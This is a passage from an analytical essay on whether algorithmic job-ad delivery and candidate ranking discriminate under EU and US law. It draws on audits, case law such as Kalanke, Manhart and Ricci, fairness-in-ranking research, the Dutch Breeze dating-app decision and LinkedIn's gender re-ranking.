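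The date of an audit matters too. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18 to 9 percent. Audits in those two years would have reported different results, and neither could have shown whether the gap narrowed because the agency had become fairer or only because it had become busier.

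### Tests of language models that rank applicants

An auditor can change who a CV appears to belong to and keep everything else the same. Economists have done this for decades by sending employers identical applications under different names. Researchers now run the same test on language models thousands of times in an afternoon.

Tests of language models on CVs have produced mixed results. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used language models to match CVs to job descriptions. The models favoured white-associated names in 85 percent of the tests and women's names in only 11 percent. In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jiafu An and others had five chat models score about 361,000 invented CVs. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and Black men got lower ones. Also in 2025, David Rozado had 22 models choose between a man's and a woman's CV for 70 occupations and found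 that they preferred the woman. They also tended to prefer whichever candidate came first in the prompt, which is a form of position bias. The tasks and models differed, so a finding about one system is weak evidence about another, or about the same system after an update.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, tried to make such tests practical to repeat whenever a company retrains its model. Most of the team work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They had language models write 100 neutral CVs and then produce versions that signalled a candidate's sex, age, place of residence, language or disability, but not race. A ranking model of the kind used in hiring software then ranked all the versions for five jobs.

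Scores barely changed, and the variants stayed on the shortlist about as often as the originals, within the researchers' tolerances. The borderline results came from the order of the list. The measures included the average number of places a candidate moved, up or down, when only the personal signal changed, and the overall quality of the ranking. One borderline result concerned the neutral CVs, so the test probably picked up some noise.

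The number of places a candidate moves is a crude measure of the change in her exposure. On the logarithmic curve, a candidate who slips from first to second loses 37 percent of her exposure, while one who slips from 40th to 41st loses less than 1 percent. An average of places moved counts both drops equally. The test also used invented CVs and a stand-in for commercial ranking software, so it demonstrates a method but does not show that any product on the market is unbiased. Companies could run the test on their own systems, but Derek Mobley would need Workday's cooperation or a court order to run it on Workday's system.

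### Audits as evidence

A paired-ad test is well suited to the first step of a legal claim. Global Witness's simpler tests were enough for the Dutch Institute to presume discrimination. American disparate impact law requires a link between the disparity and a particular practice, and a paired-ad test provides this almost automatically, because everything except ad delivery is the same for both ads. The creators who sued YouTube had no such comparison.

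The platform can still object that the audit describes another time and place. Imana and colleagues tested Facebook in North Carolina in February 2021. Meta has since introduced the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which brings the audience of some ads closer to the make-up of the eligible audience, and in 2025 Imana and colleagues adapted the paired design to test it. A claimant needs evidence from roughly the period when she missed the ads. The 2021 audit cost close to 5,000 dollars, which a campaign group can afford but few job seekers can.

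The Barcelona audit would establish a gap but not the vendor's part in it. That may matter less if the claimant sues the organisation that runs the whole hiring process. Title VII lets a claimant treat a decision process as a single practice if she can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to pay in the 1989 *Danfoss* case. The employer's pay system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less on average, so the Court required the employer to prove that the system did not discriminate. If a court extended this approach to hiring, it could hold missing records against the organisation that failed to keep them. It would be harder to hold them against TalentClue, because the company might argue that the analysts had chosen every filter.

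Outside audits can't prove motive. However, the transparent pictures suggest that software sorted the ads before any viewer had reacted, which makes a prejudiced employee an unlikely cause. A paired test also can't show whether the software used a person's sex or something associated with it, such as the pages she follows. That distinction can decide whether a case is about direct or indirect discrimination. In the Dutch case, Meta itself acknowledged that gender can be one of the data points.

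The audits also don't measure lost jobs. Suppose the share of Black users among a job ad's viewers differs by 8 points from that of its paired ad, as it did for DeVry's. Among 1,500 viewers, that is 120 people. If 1 percent of viewers click, the gap amounts to about one click, and most clicks don't lead to a job. Over millions of ads the effect could be large, but no audit has tracked whether people missed out on jobs because they weren't shown an ad. The audits also measure differences between groups, not what happened to any one person. The woman who missed the sawmill's ad could use one to show that Facebook steers such ads towards men, but she would still have to persuade an American federal court that it had steered this one away from her.

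## Does predicted relevance justify unequal exposure?

Suppose the woman who missed the sawmill's job ad has a paired-ad test from the right month showing that the platform steered the ad towards men, and a court accepts that missing it left her worse off. The platform will probably answer that it showed the ad to the people most likely to click, and that more of them were men. In Europe, the platform can generally use that defence only if the discrimination is indirect, because direct discrimination can rarely be justified.

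*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with *Test-Achats* (2011), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that insurers could not set premiums by sex, even though sex helps predict claims. The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result in *Manhart* (1978). Los Angeles's water and power department took larger pension contributions from women because women live longer on average, and the Court held that the department could not treat each woman according to a fact about women in general.

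### Software that discriminates directly

Most European lawyers who have written about biased algorithms treat the problem as indirect discrimination, as the Dutch and French equality bodies did with Meta's ad delivery. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that this is a mistake, and that some common kinds of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination.

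Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, describes the two forms this can take. Software may use a criterion that is itself discriminatory, for instance by giving a lower score to applicants who attended a girls' school, or it may reproduce a biased way of deciding. A recruiter who unknowingly prefers men discriminates directly, at least under British case law. If a model learns from that recruiter's choices to prefer men's traits, Adams-Prassl et al. think the law should treat the model's choices the same way.

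Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a program that an employee of a British medical school wrote in the 1980s to reproduce the selectors' past decisions on applicants. To make the results match, he gave women and non-white applicants negative weights. The Commission for Racial Equality concluded that the school had discriminated illegally. A modern model could learn similar weights from the same records without anyone entering them.

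Whether a programmer was morally at fault would not matter much in EU law. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) explains that direct discrimination doesn't require moral wrongdoing, so it covers more cases than disparate treatment does in the US.

### What counts as "inextricably linked"

A rule can discriminate directly without mentioning a protected ground. The Court of Justice decides case by case whether the rule's criterion is "inextricably linked" to such a ground.

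| Case | Criterion | Protected ground | Linked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dekker* (1990) | Pregnancy | Sex | Yes |
| *Hay* (2013) | Marriage, where same-sex couples could not marry | Sexual orientation | Yes |
| *Jyske Finans* (2017) | Country of birth | Ethnic origin | No |
| *Bedi* (2018) | Entitlement to early retirement | Disability | No |
| *WABE* (2021) | Wearing any visible sign of belief | Religion or belief | No |
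| *Müller* (2021) | Wearing a large, conspicuous sign of belief | Religion or belief | Possibly |

In *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, Parviainen (2024) finds three patterns in these and similar cases. The Court may find a link if the criterion affects only the protected group, if it affects everyone in that group, or if it completely excludes the group or a clearly defined part of it. The third is the most useful for recruitment software because it applies even if the criterion also excludes other people. In *Hay*, a French bank gave extra leave and a bonus to employees who got married. That was direct discrimination against gay employees, even though straight employees in civil partnerships also missed out.

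Parviainen applies the patterns to a CV-screening tool whose audit found that it favoured applicants called Jared and applicants who had played lacrosse at high school. Parviainen considers the name inextricably linked to sex, because almost no women are called Jared. Lacrosse probably isn't, since some women play it and most men don't. A filter that rejects every CV containing the word "maternity" might not be either, because it would also reject a man who had worked on a maternity ward.

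British judges would probably not consider the Jared filter direct discrimination, because it also disadvantages every man with another name. According to Weerts and colleagues, they require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages belongs to the protected group. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men aged 60 to 64 lost out because of the difference, so the policy discriminated directly.

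Weerts and colleagues propose a two-part test for algorithms. The first part, proxy capacity, is met if some feature or combination of features in the model is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. The second, proxy use, is met if the model relied on that link and someone fared worse as a result. They suggest that the link usually has to be certain, not just likely, so that the claimant can say the criterion would not have applied to her but for her sex. The criterion must also have significantly influenced the outcome, though it need not be the main cause.

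Predicted clicks on a job ad fit this test badly. The prediction may combine hundreds of signals, such as pages followed and past clicks, and a woman can rarely say that any one of them would be different if she were a man. A combination of features might meet the test. For example, if a school once admitted only boys, the people who attended it and are old enough to have done so at that time are all men. But most combinations will be less exact. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a group defined by car model, postcode and a range of birth years, in which 90 percent of people have dark skin. The Court of Justice has not said whether 90 percent would be enough.

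If the system uses sex itself, as Meta accepted that its own can, the claimant doesn't need a proxy at all.

Parviainen sees another route for systems whose features nobody can interpret. In the Bulgarian electricity case, the Court asked whether ethnic origin had "determined the decision" to hang the meters high. An applicant might argue by analogy that a model favours men because it learned from the employer's past hires, who were mostly men. Parviainen admits that this argument goes further than the Court did, and that employers may be unable to remove every trace of past inequality from their data.

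Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, would separate direct from indirect discrimination by the decision-maker's reasons. On their account, someone discriminates directly when they take a person's protected characteristic as a reason to treat her worse. This describes a prejudiced manager well, but it is harder to apply to an ad auction in which nobody considers a woman's sex and she misses the ad because her predicted click rate is low.

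The argument for direct discrimination therefore seems strongest against software that copies people's judgements of others, such as a recruiter search trained on recruiters' choices. It is weaker against software that predicts what viewers themselves will do, unless the viewers' sex is one of the inputs.

### "Because of" sex

American claimants have a harder time challenging the use of proxies. To decide whether an employer acted "because of" race or sex, courts look for intent to discriminate or a rule that openly uses the protected trait. Weerts and colleagues report that most scholars therefore think a developer can avoid disparate treatment by leaving the trait out of the model, as long as nobody deliberately chose a proxy for it.

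Two Supreme Court cases show how narrow the test can be. In 1976 the Court held that an employer's sickness plan could exclude pregnancy without discriminating by sex, and Congress had to amend the statute two years later to reverse that ruling. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the Court held that dismissing a worker to avoid paying his pension is not in itself age discrimination, although pension rights usually come with long service. A platform that predicts clicks from browsing history could rely on *Hazen Paper*. If it also used sex to make the prediction, *Manhart* would be the closer precedent, because the pension fund lost that case even though its prediction was accurate.

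### Justifying the sawmill's ad

Under EU law, indirect discrimination is justified only if the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are suitable and necessary. A means is not necessary if a less discriminatory one would work as well. Courts may also weigh the benefit against the harm.

The sawmill could say it wants to reach people who might apply, which is surely a legitimate aim. According to Kelly-Lyth, who cites the Court's rulings on part-time workers, saving money is probably not enough by itself. The platform's interest in selling more clicks looks like an even weaker justification.

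It is less clear that clicks are a suitable way to find applicants. Suppose 3 percent of the men who see the ad click on it, and 2 percent of those go on to apply. Among women, 1 percent click and 6 percent of those apply. Ten thousand views by either group then produce six applications, but the men click 300 times and the women 100 times. A system that maximises clicks will show the ad to men, although the sawmill would get as many applications by showing it to women.

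The state agency that advertised help for small businesses reached a more balanced audience when it asked Google for useful website visits instead of clicks, though the cause was unclear. A claimant could cite such a setting as a less discriminatory alternative.

If women who click are no more likely to apply than men, the sawmill has a better defence. Ten thousand views by men still bring six applications, but 10,000 views split evenly between men and women bring four. To get six from a mixed audience, the sawmill would have to buy 15,000 views, and it could argue that a small employer can't be expected to pay 50% more for its advertising. A court might accept that argument more readily from the sawmill than from the platform, which doesn't set the prices but runs the auction and profits from every sale.

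The American test of job-relatedness and business necessity fits the ad badly, because a person's likelihood of clicking is no evidence of whether she can operate a saw. The employer would have to argue that the test suits exams and interviews better than advertising, and that the business need is to fill the job. Even if a court agreed, the claimant could propose the setting that optimizes for applications instead of clicks.

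### Justifying a recruiter search

A recruiter search starts with a stronger defence because its purpose is to find suitable people. Kelly-Lyth discusses the lawyer Philipp Hacker's argument that an accurate model will often pass the whole EU test, because its task provides the legitimate aim and human selection is unlikely to be as effective.

Kelly-Lyth objects that accuracy depends on what the model predicts. Her example is a tool that scores applicants highly if they speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports, because people with these traits have been promoted quickly at the company. If the managers who decide promotions favour men, the tool may be very good at predicting an unfair result. She thinks courts could require the employer to explain why slow speech matters for the job, and could refuse to treat "culture fit" as a legitimate aim, though existing case law may not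 go that far.

The employer may also say that the software is fairer than its managers. Kelly-Lyth accepts that this could justify a biased tool if no less biased option is available. But the employer usually has other options, such as training its managers or giving their evaluations less weight. A justification that works today may also fail once a better tool appears.

Unequal exposure is hardest to justify when scores differ only slightly. The six software applicants had scores between 0.77 and 0.82. If a platform treated scores that close as a tie and shuffled the six for each search, every applicant would get the same average exposure, and the list would lose about 0.8 percent of its discounted relevance. The shuffle doesn't use anyone's sex. With scores this close, a platform would struggle to show that its strict order was necessary, because the shuffle loses so little relevance.

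In 2020, a court in Bologna found that the delivery company Deliveroo's ranking of its riders was indirectly discriminatory. Deliveroo scored riders partly on whether they turned up for booked shifts, and those with better scores could choose future shifts first. Riders lost points for missing a shift even if they were on strike. *Counterfactual fairness*, an analysis of the case, reports that Deliveroo did not deduct points when a rider had an accident at work or the platform broke down. The court took this as a sign that ignoring other reasons for absence was the company's choice and not a technical limitation. A platform that already adjusts its ranking for some purposes may struggle to argue that it could not do so for others.

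### Customers' preferences and predicted clicks

Companies accused of discrimination have often blamed their customers, usually without success. Asma Bougnaoui was a design engineer at Micropole, a French IT consultancy. In 2009 a customer complained that her Islamic headscarf had upset some of its staff and asked for "no veil next time". Micropole dismissed her when she refused to take it off for customer visits. In *Bougnaoui and ADDH* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a customer's wishes cannot be a genuine occupational requirement, which is the exception that might have excused direct discrimination.

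Under the ruling, if Micropole had a general rule against visible signs of belief, the discrimination might be indirect, and a policy of neutrality towards customers could justify it. In *WABE* the Court added that an employer must show a genuine need for such a policy. Customers' feelings can therefore still matter if the company first turns them into a neutral rule.

Pan American World Airways hired only women as cabin attendants and argued that passengers preferred them. Celio Diaz sued after the airline turned him down. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways, Inc.* (1971), the Fifth Circuit held that an airline's essential business is to carry passengers safely, and that the more pleasant atmosphere women supposedly created was tangential to it. Passengers' preferences could count only if the airline could not do its main job without satisfying them.

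Neither case settles how the law applies when software turns preferences into scores. The answer may depend on whose clicks the software predicts. In a recruiter search, the recruiter is the customer and may dislike the candidate. If the system ranks a woman lower because recruiters contact women less often, the platform is acting on its customers' preferences, as Micropole did. Kelly-Lyth makes the same point about a tool that predicts sales for an employer whose clients prefer men. The tool partly predicts whom the clients will like, so using it to decide promotions could be direct discrimination.

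The Google ads that suggested arrest records alongside names given mostly to Black babies may be another example. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius presume that Google's system learned the bias from which ads users clicked.

The sawmill's ad is different because the platform predicts the woman's own click, and no customer has objected to her. Her complaint is closer to the one in *Manhart*, since the platform has judged her by what other women do. The platform has a better answer if it relied on her personal history and she had scrolled past dozens of ads for manual work, which looks like respect for her choices. But if earlier auctions seldom showed her such ads, she had few chances to click on one, and the prediction partly reflects the platform's own past decisions.

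### Clicks as a measure of merit

The computer scientists' fairness measures mostly take relevance as given, and a platform could cite one of them as evidence that its ranking gives people the exposure they deserve. Balagopalan (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, summarises research with Abigail Jacobs and Asia Biega, who helped propose equity of attention, on whether relevance can justify exposure in this way. They first ask who benefits from a ranking. A job seeker gains from being seen by employers who are likely to hire her, whereas an employer gains from seeing people who are qualified and will stay, so a ranking based on one of these may be a poor guide to the other.

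They then list five properties that relevance scores need to stand in for what people deserve. The scores should put people in the right order, settle down as more data comes in, and come out the same when the measurement is repeated. They should also be proportional to people's true worth and have the same overall distribution. The researchers simulated biased clicks on data for which they assumed the true worth was known, and inferred relevance from the clicks. The order was right in every dataset, but the distribution did not match that of true worth, and the measured fairness of the rankings changed by small but significant amounts. So scores may be good enough for sorting a list but not for dividing attention in proportion to them.

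Suppose a man and a woman are equally suitable, and recruiters open either profile 30 percent of the times they notice it. The man is ranked first and the woman second. If attention follows the logarithmic curve, recruiters will notice him 100 times in 100 searches and her 63 times, so he will get 30 clicks and she will get 19. A model that estimates relevance from clicks per search, without adjusting for position, will put his at 0.30 and hers at 0.19.

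Engineers can correct for this by dividing each person's clicks by the number of times recruiters probably looked, which brings both scores back to 0.30. This doesn't correct for prejudice. If recruiters open the woman's profile only 24 percent of the times they notice it, because she is a woman, she gets 15 clicks and a corrected score of 0.24. Giving her four-fifths of the man's exposure would then satisfy Singh and Joachims' constraint that exposure be proportional to relevance, even though her lower score is a result of the recruiters' prejudice.

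Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Bias preservation in machine learning*, call fairness metrics "bias preserving" if they treat the existing state of the world as a neutral starting point. They think EU law aims to change unequal conditions as well as to stop new discrimination, so a company that chooses such a metric may have to justify the choice. Exposure in proportion to predicted clicks seems to be bias preserving in this sense. A platform could not defend itself merely by showing that it met this target, since the claimant objects to the target itself.

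### When the scores are less certain for one group

Relevance scores can also disadvantage a group without being biased against it. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) describes a hypothetical college with 12,000 applicants for 500 places. A model estimates each applicant's chance of being qualified, and staff read the files from the highest estimate to the lowest. The college has plenty of data on a majority group and little on a minority group, so the model can tell strong majority applicants from weak ones but gives every minority applicant the same middling score.

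| Applicants | Number | Estimated chance of being qualified | Expected number qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, strong files | 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 |
| Majority, weak files | 9,000 | 0.01 | 90 |
| Minority | 2,000 | 0.1 | 200 |

The estimates are right on average for both groups. About the same share of each group is qualified, 9.9 percent of the majority and 10 percent of the minority. But the staff will fill the 500 places after reading about 556 files, all from the majority. The 200 qualified minority applicants have no chance, because the model couldn't distinguish them from the 1,800 unqualified ones.

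Rastogi and Joachims propose that, at every point down the list, staff should have seen the same fraction of each group's qualified applicants. In this example, the college would admit about 416 people from the majority and 84 from the minority. Staff would have to read roughly 1,300 files, more than twice as many as before but fewer than the 5,000 or so that a completely random order would require. The loss of efficiency is smaller in another of their examples, in which a medical trial ranks 25 candidates. The first few names on the fairer list would include 3.0 eligible people on average, compared with 3.3 on the list sorted by score.

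Something similar could happen in a recruiter search to people with short profiles or unusual careers, if they belong disproportionately to one group. A claim would have to rest on indirect discrimination, since the score doesn't use group membership. The college or platform would defend itself by pointing to the extra work of reading more files, which is a serious argument when the work more than doubles. But the claimant could reply that the operator is partly responsible for the model's lack of information. Rastogi and Joachims give the example of applicants who lack grades in advanced courses because their schools don't offer any. An interview or a careful reading of the references might reveal their ability, but only if somebody reaches their files in the ranking.

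The proposal depends on the staff judging each file correctly once they open it. If they are biased too, a fairer order will help less.

### Why rankings still need relevance

None of these criticisms shows that a ranking can do without relevance. A recruiter looking for a night nurse doesn't benefit from seeing software developers, and the developers don't benefit from messages about night shifts. Each irrelevant profile ranked above the nurses also pushes them further down the list. Equal exposure regardless of relevance would also give users a reason to stop reading and advertisers a reason to leave, which in time would reduce everyone's exposure.

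A strict rule of equal results can hurt the group it is meant to help. *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 article on regulating AI, gives the example of software that predicts reoffending. Women reoffend less often than men, so a model that had to classify both groups as dangerous at the same rate would be unfair to women.

Existing discrimination law relies on comparators and allows justifications, so it never requires equal exposure regardless of relevance. Claimants and platforms disagree about which kind of relevance counts and who must prove that the score measures it.

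Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a test that neither ignores relevance nor simply accepts the platform's score. An auditor estimates how qualified each person is, then looks for gaps between similarly qualified members of different groups, whether or not anyone intended them. Controlling for every feature the system uses would defeat the test's purpose. If an auditor of the CV tool compared lacrosse players only with other lacrosse players, and non-players only with other non-players, the tool might look fair even though lacrosse was the reason women ranked lower.

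For a recruiter search, the auditor would compare men and women with the same chance of doing the job well and see whether the women still ranked lower. That requires a reliable record of who did well after being hired, but most platforms have much better records of clicks than of job performance.

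## May a platform correct exposure by group, and does it work?

A platform that cannot justify a gap in exposure has to close it, and in a ranked list one person can move up only if another moves down. Suppose recruiting software moves a woman from fourth place to second because women were ranking low in its results. A man she passes loses exposure because of his sex, and the laws that protect her also protect him. Lawyers disagree about when such a correction prevents discrimination and when it is itself discrimination.

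### Positive action in the EU

In EU law, positive action means deliberate measures in favour of a disadvantaged group, from advertising a job where women will see it to reserving posts for them. The equality directives allow member states to adopt such measures but don't require them to. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, note that some national laws on positive action cover private companies and others don't, so a platform's freedom to take such measures depends partly on the country.

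The Court of Justice set the limits in cases about public employers. In *Kalanke* (1995), a man and a woman were equally qualified to become a section manager in Bremen, and the woman got the post because women were under-represented at that pay grade. The Court held this unlawful because it gave women "absolute and unconditional priority". In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted another German rule that preferred equally qualified women, because this one had a saving clause, an exception that let the employer choose a man if something specific to him tipped the balance. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected a Swedish rule that let a university hire a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

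Under these rulings, sex can break a tie, but not automatically. Both conditions are hard to apply in software, and the first difficulty is deciding what counts as a tie. Weerts and colleagues ask whether preferring a woman who scored 0.90 to a man who scored 0.92 would be positive action at all. They expect judges to find the question hard, because a precise score can look more certain than it is. They suggest that a rule could treat scores within a certain range, such as 0.05, as equal, and then prefer the under-represented group. The scores of the six software applicants all fall within such a range, so the platform could treat them as tied and rank the three women first.

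The platform would still need a saving clause. It could argue that the recruiter provides one, since she sees the whole list and can choose a man from lower down. Weerts and colleagues think human oversight would have to be effective in practice. If the recruiter reads only three profiles, all of women, she has not considered whether anything about the men should tip the balance in a man's favor.

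*Badeck* (2000) is more favourable to platforms. The Court approved a scheme in the German state of Hesse that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where women were under-represented. An interview gave them an extra opportunity without deciding who got the job. A high place in a list is also an opportunity to be considered, but an employer can usually interview one more person without dropping anyone, while moving one person up a list moves someone else down.

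### The Breeze decision

In 2023 a Dutch dating app, Breeze, asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could change its algorithm to help dark-skinned users. According to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), Breeze had roughly 30,000 active users a month and showed each only a handful of profiles a day. Users of many other apps can reject suggestions until better ones appear, but Breeze users can't, so the algorithm largely determines whom they might meet.

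The algorithm favoured profiles that it predicted would lead to a match, based on profile texts and past likes. It had no access to photographs, and Breeze did not ask about ethnicity. But some users complained that their suggestions lacked diversity. Breeze concluded that this was probably because most of its users were light-skinned and people often prefer partners of their own ethnicity, so dark-skinned users matched less often and the algorithm showed them less.

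The Institute held that an app that works worse for dark-skinned users gives them less access to a service. Since the algorithm had no data on ethnicity, the discrimination was indirect. Users may choose dates by whatever preferences they like, but Breeze may not amplify those preferences. Breeze had offered no justification, so the Institute concluded that Breeze was required, not just allowed, to remove the effect. This would not be positive discrimination, the Dutch term for positive action, because dark-skinned users would gain a more equal position, not a privileged one.

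The ban on amplifying preferences is stricter than it sounds. Suppose users like 30 percent of the light-skinned profiles they see and 24 percent of the dark-skinned ones.

| How the app shares out exposure | Times shown (light, dark) | Likes (light, dark) | Gap in likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 100, 100 | 30, 24 | 20% |
| In proportion to popularity | 100, 80 | 30, 19 | 36% |
| Strongly favouring popular profiles | 100, 50 | 30, 12 | 60% |

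Exposure in proportion to popularity already widens the gap that users' preferences create, even though it would satisfy Singh and Joachims' second constraint if popularity counted as relevance. If the Institute meant its words literally, only equal exposure would comply. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius also consider equal exposure the more natural standard for dating, because the alternative implies that some ethnic groups deserve more attention than others. They add that the decision doesn't say whether an app may reproduce users' preferences without amplifying them.

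Equal exposure can also be the wrong goal. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a minority whose members usually find a partner on the first date and leave the app. The app would show them less often than members of a group that likes to date around, without harming anyone. An auditor could compare only equally active users, but people may become less active because the app rarely shows them.

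The decision is weaker evidence than its result suggests. The Institute accepted Breeze's account of its own app without statistical evidence and never decided whether the discrimination was illegal. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have justified its algorithm, since finding people suitable dates is a plausible aim. Breeze had no reason to try, because it wanted permission to change the algorithm.

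The Institute had been much stricter with Eindhoven University of Technology, which in 2019 temporarily reserved all its academic vacancies for women. The Institute found the policy unlawful and approved it only after the university restricted it to disciplines where women held less than 35 percent of posts. Breeze, by contrast, wanted to stop its own software from putting people at a disadvantage.

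### Removing a bias or granting a preference

Weerts and colleagues agree with the Breeze decision and apply its reasoning to algorithms in general. They argue that a correction is a preference only if the uncorrected system treated people equally, and they call the assumption that it did the "neutrality fallacy". If a recruiter is slow to see ambition in women, her past decisions understate their qualifications, and a model trained on those decisions will copy the bias. Removing that bias does not give women a preference.

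The man and the woman are equally suitable, but recruiters open his profile 30 percent of the times they notice it and hers 24 percent. Raising her score from 0.24 to 0.30 removes the effect of the recruiters' prejudice. Raising it to 0.35 favours her, and the *Kalanke* line of cases would apply. The man loses a place either way, but in the first case he had it only because of the prejudice.

It is hard to know how much of a gap between groups to correct, because click data look the same whether recruiters are prejudiced or have noticed a real difference in experience. Weerts and colleagues accept this and say that a company needs outside evidence of the bias, such as research on the field or a better measure of the same quality. They distrust methods that simply equalise the results of two groups, because these treat the whole gap as an error and so may overcorrect and end up as positive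 action. They prefer to change what the model predicts, or to estimate the bias and subtract it.

There is a similar argument about accuracy. In Rastogi and Joachims' example, a model gave every minority applicant the same middling score because it had too little data to tell them apart. Giving minority examples more weight during training may let the model distinguish these applicants without making it worse at judging anyone else. In that case nobody receives less favourable treatment, although the extra weight can distort the scores if the proportion of qualified people differs between groups.

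The argument works best when a company can show that its measurements are wrong. It doesn't help much when the measurements are right and the inequality arose earlier, for instance because fewer women studied engineering. Moving women up a list of engineers for that reason is preferential treatment, and in the EU it has to meet the conditions for positive action.

### Adjusting scores in the United States

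In the 1980s, the US federal employment service tested jobseekers and reported each one's percentile among others of the same race. A Black and a white applicant could get the same percentile with different raw scores. Congress banned the practice in 1991. Section 703(l) of Title VII makes it unlawful to "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for", or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Weerts and colleagues' argument would start from bias in the test, but the section makes no exception for biased tests.

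An employer cannot simply discard test results because of a racial disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of its firefighter promotion exams, which would have let it promote no Black candidates to the open posts, because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. It held that an employer may take such a race-conscious step only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design one that is fair to all groups.

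*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) made such lawsuits easier to bring. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, lost a promotion to a lesbian colleague and then her own post to a gay man. Some federal courts had required majority-group plaintiffs to produce extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement because Title VII protects individuals and applies the same standard to all of them.

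The Supreme Court was more accepting of corrections in an older case, *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). A California county had promoted Diane Joyce, who scored 73 in an interview, over Paul Johnson, who scored 75. None of the agency's 238 skilled craft workers was a woman, and its plan allowed managers to count sex as one factor. The Court upheld the promotion, but it might not do so today. Weerts and colleagues point out that its 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions contains statements of principle that may apply well beyond universities.

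### LinkedIn's representative re-ranking

In 2019 Sahin Cem Geyik, Stuart Ambler and Krishnaram Kenthapadi described how LinkedIn had begun to correct the gender balance of its recruiter search results. For each search, the system finds the share of women among the members who match the request. It then builds the list from the top, keeping the shares of women and men at every point close to their shares among the matching members. Within each sex, the system still ranks members by score.

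If a list of three men and three women has to be balanced at every second place, the best man comes first, the best woman second, and so on. The women's average exposure rises from 55 to 75 percent of the men's, while the third man drops from third place to fifth and loses 23 percent of his exposure. LinkedIn's system worked as a technical remedy. In a trial with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, it nearly tripled the share of searches with representative results, and the number of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the system for all users of its recruiting tool.

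The third man could argue that section 703(l) forbids it. He would have to show that LinkedIn's score is an employment-related test, and that LinkedIn is an employer, an employment agency or an employer's agent, as Judge Lin thought it plausible that Workday was. LinkedIn would reply that its score partly predicts whether a recruiter will write to someone and whether that person will answer, and that this does not test anyone's ability. If a court still called the score a test, he would have an easy case, because the system changes the order on the basis of sex.

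Even without section 703(l), the third man could still claim ordinary disparate treatment. LinkedIn's best answer is that its rule doesn't favour women as such, since it may move men up in a search for nurses. But under *Manhart* the law protects individuals, and the third man gains nothing from a male nurse's better position. *Johnson* doesn't fit well either, because the county was correcting an imbalance in its own workforce, whereas LinkedIn applies its rule to every search by every employer.

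If he sued, LinkedIn would probably struggle to defend the re-ranking in an American court. A court that treats lost exposure as harm to the candidate in place 140 can hardly say that he lost nothing, and *Muldrow* requires only some harm. He would also have better evidence than she does, because he can cite LinkedIn's published description of a system that takes sex into account, while she needs an audit to show that her sex affected her rank. In this respect, a platform that openly corrects a gap faces more legal risk under American law than one that never measures it.

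In the EU, the rule could fail for a different reason. It places women by their share of the pool, however large the difference in scores. The list would be the same if the three women had scored 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, so the rule looks much more like the one in *Abrahamsson* than like a tie-break.

Some corrections avoid the problem because they don't use sex to rank people. A platform could shuffle applicants whose scores are nearly equal, or stop training its model on recruiters' biased choices. Weerts and colleagues cite the American lawyer Pauline Kim's argument that a developer may use protected characteristics while training a model, as long as the model doesn't use them to judge individual applicants. *Ricci* gives this some support, since it lets an employer consider groups when designing a test. No court has decided whether retraining a ranking model counts as designing a test or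 as altering its results.

### Data that platforms do not have

A company can't correct a gap it can't measure. Breeze did not know its users' ethnicity, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids companies from processing data that reveal it. Explicit consent is an exception, but some users will refuse, and Breeze could not tell whether those who agreed were typical. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius find no other exception in the GDPR that suits correcting bias.

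The AI Act's exception allowing the use of specially protected data to correct bias covers only high-risk systems. These include recruitment tools but not dating apps, so a recruiter search may be able to make corrections that the dating app Breeze can't. Sex and age are not specially protected data under the GDPR, which makes it easier to correct for them.

Breeze could also reduce the gap without knowing anyone's ethnicity. *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2024), an earlier draft of their article, describes a 2011 proposal to make every recommendation mutual, so that if the app shows Anna to Ben, it must also show Ben to Anna. Someone who sees ten profiles then appears to exactly ten people, so the most popular users cannot take up everyone's attention. Mutual recommendation removes only the part of the gap that comes from favouring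 popular profiles. The least popular users may also get no suggestions if the app finds nobody suitable for them.

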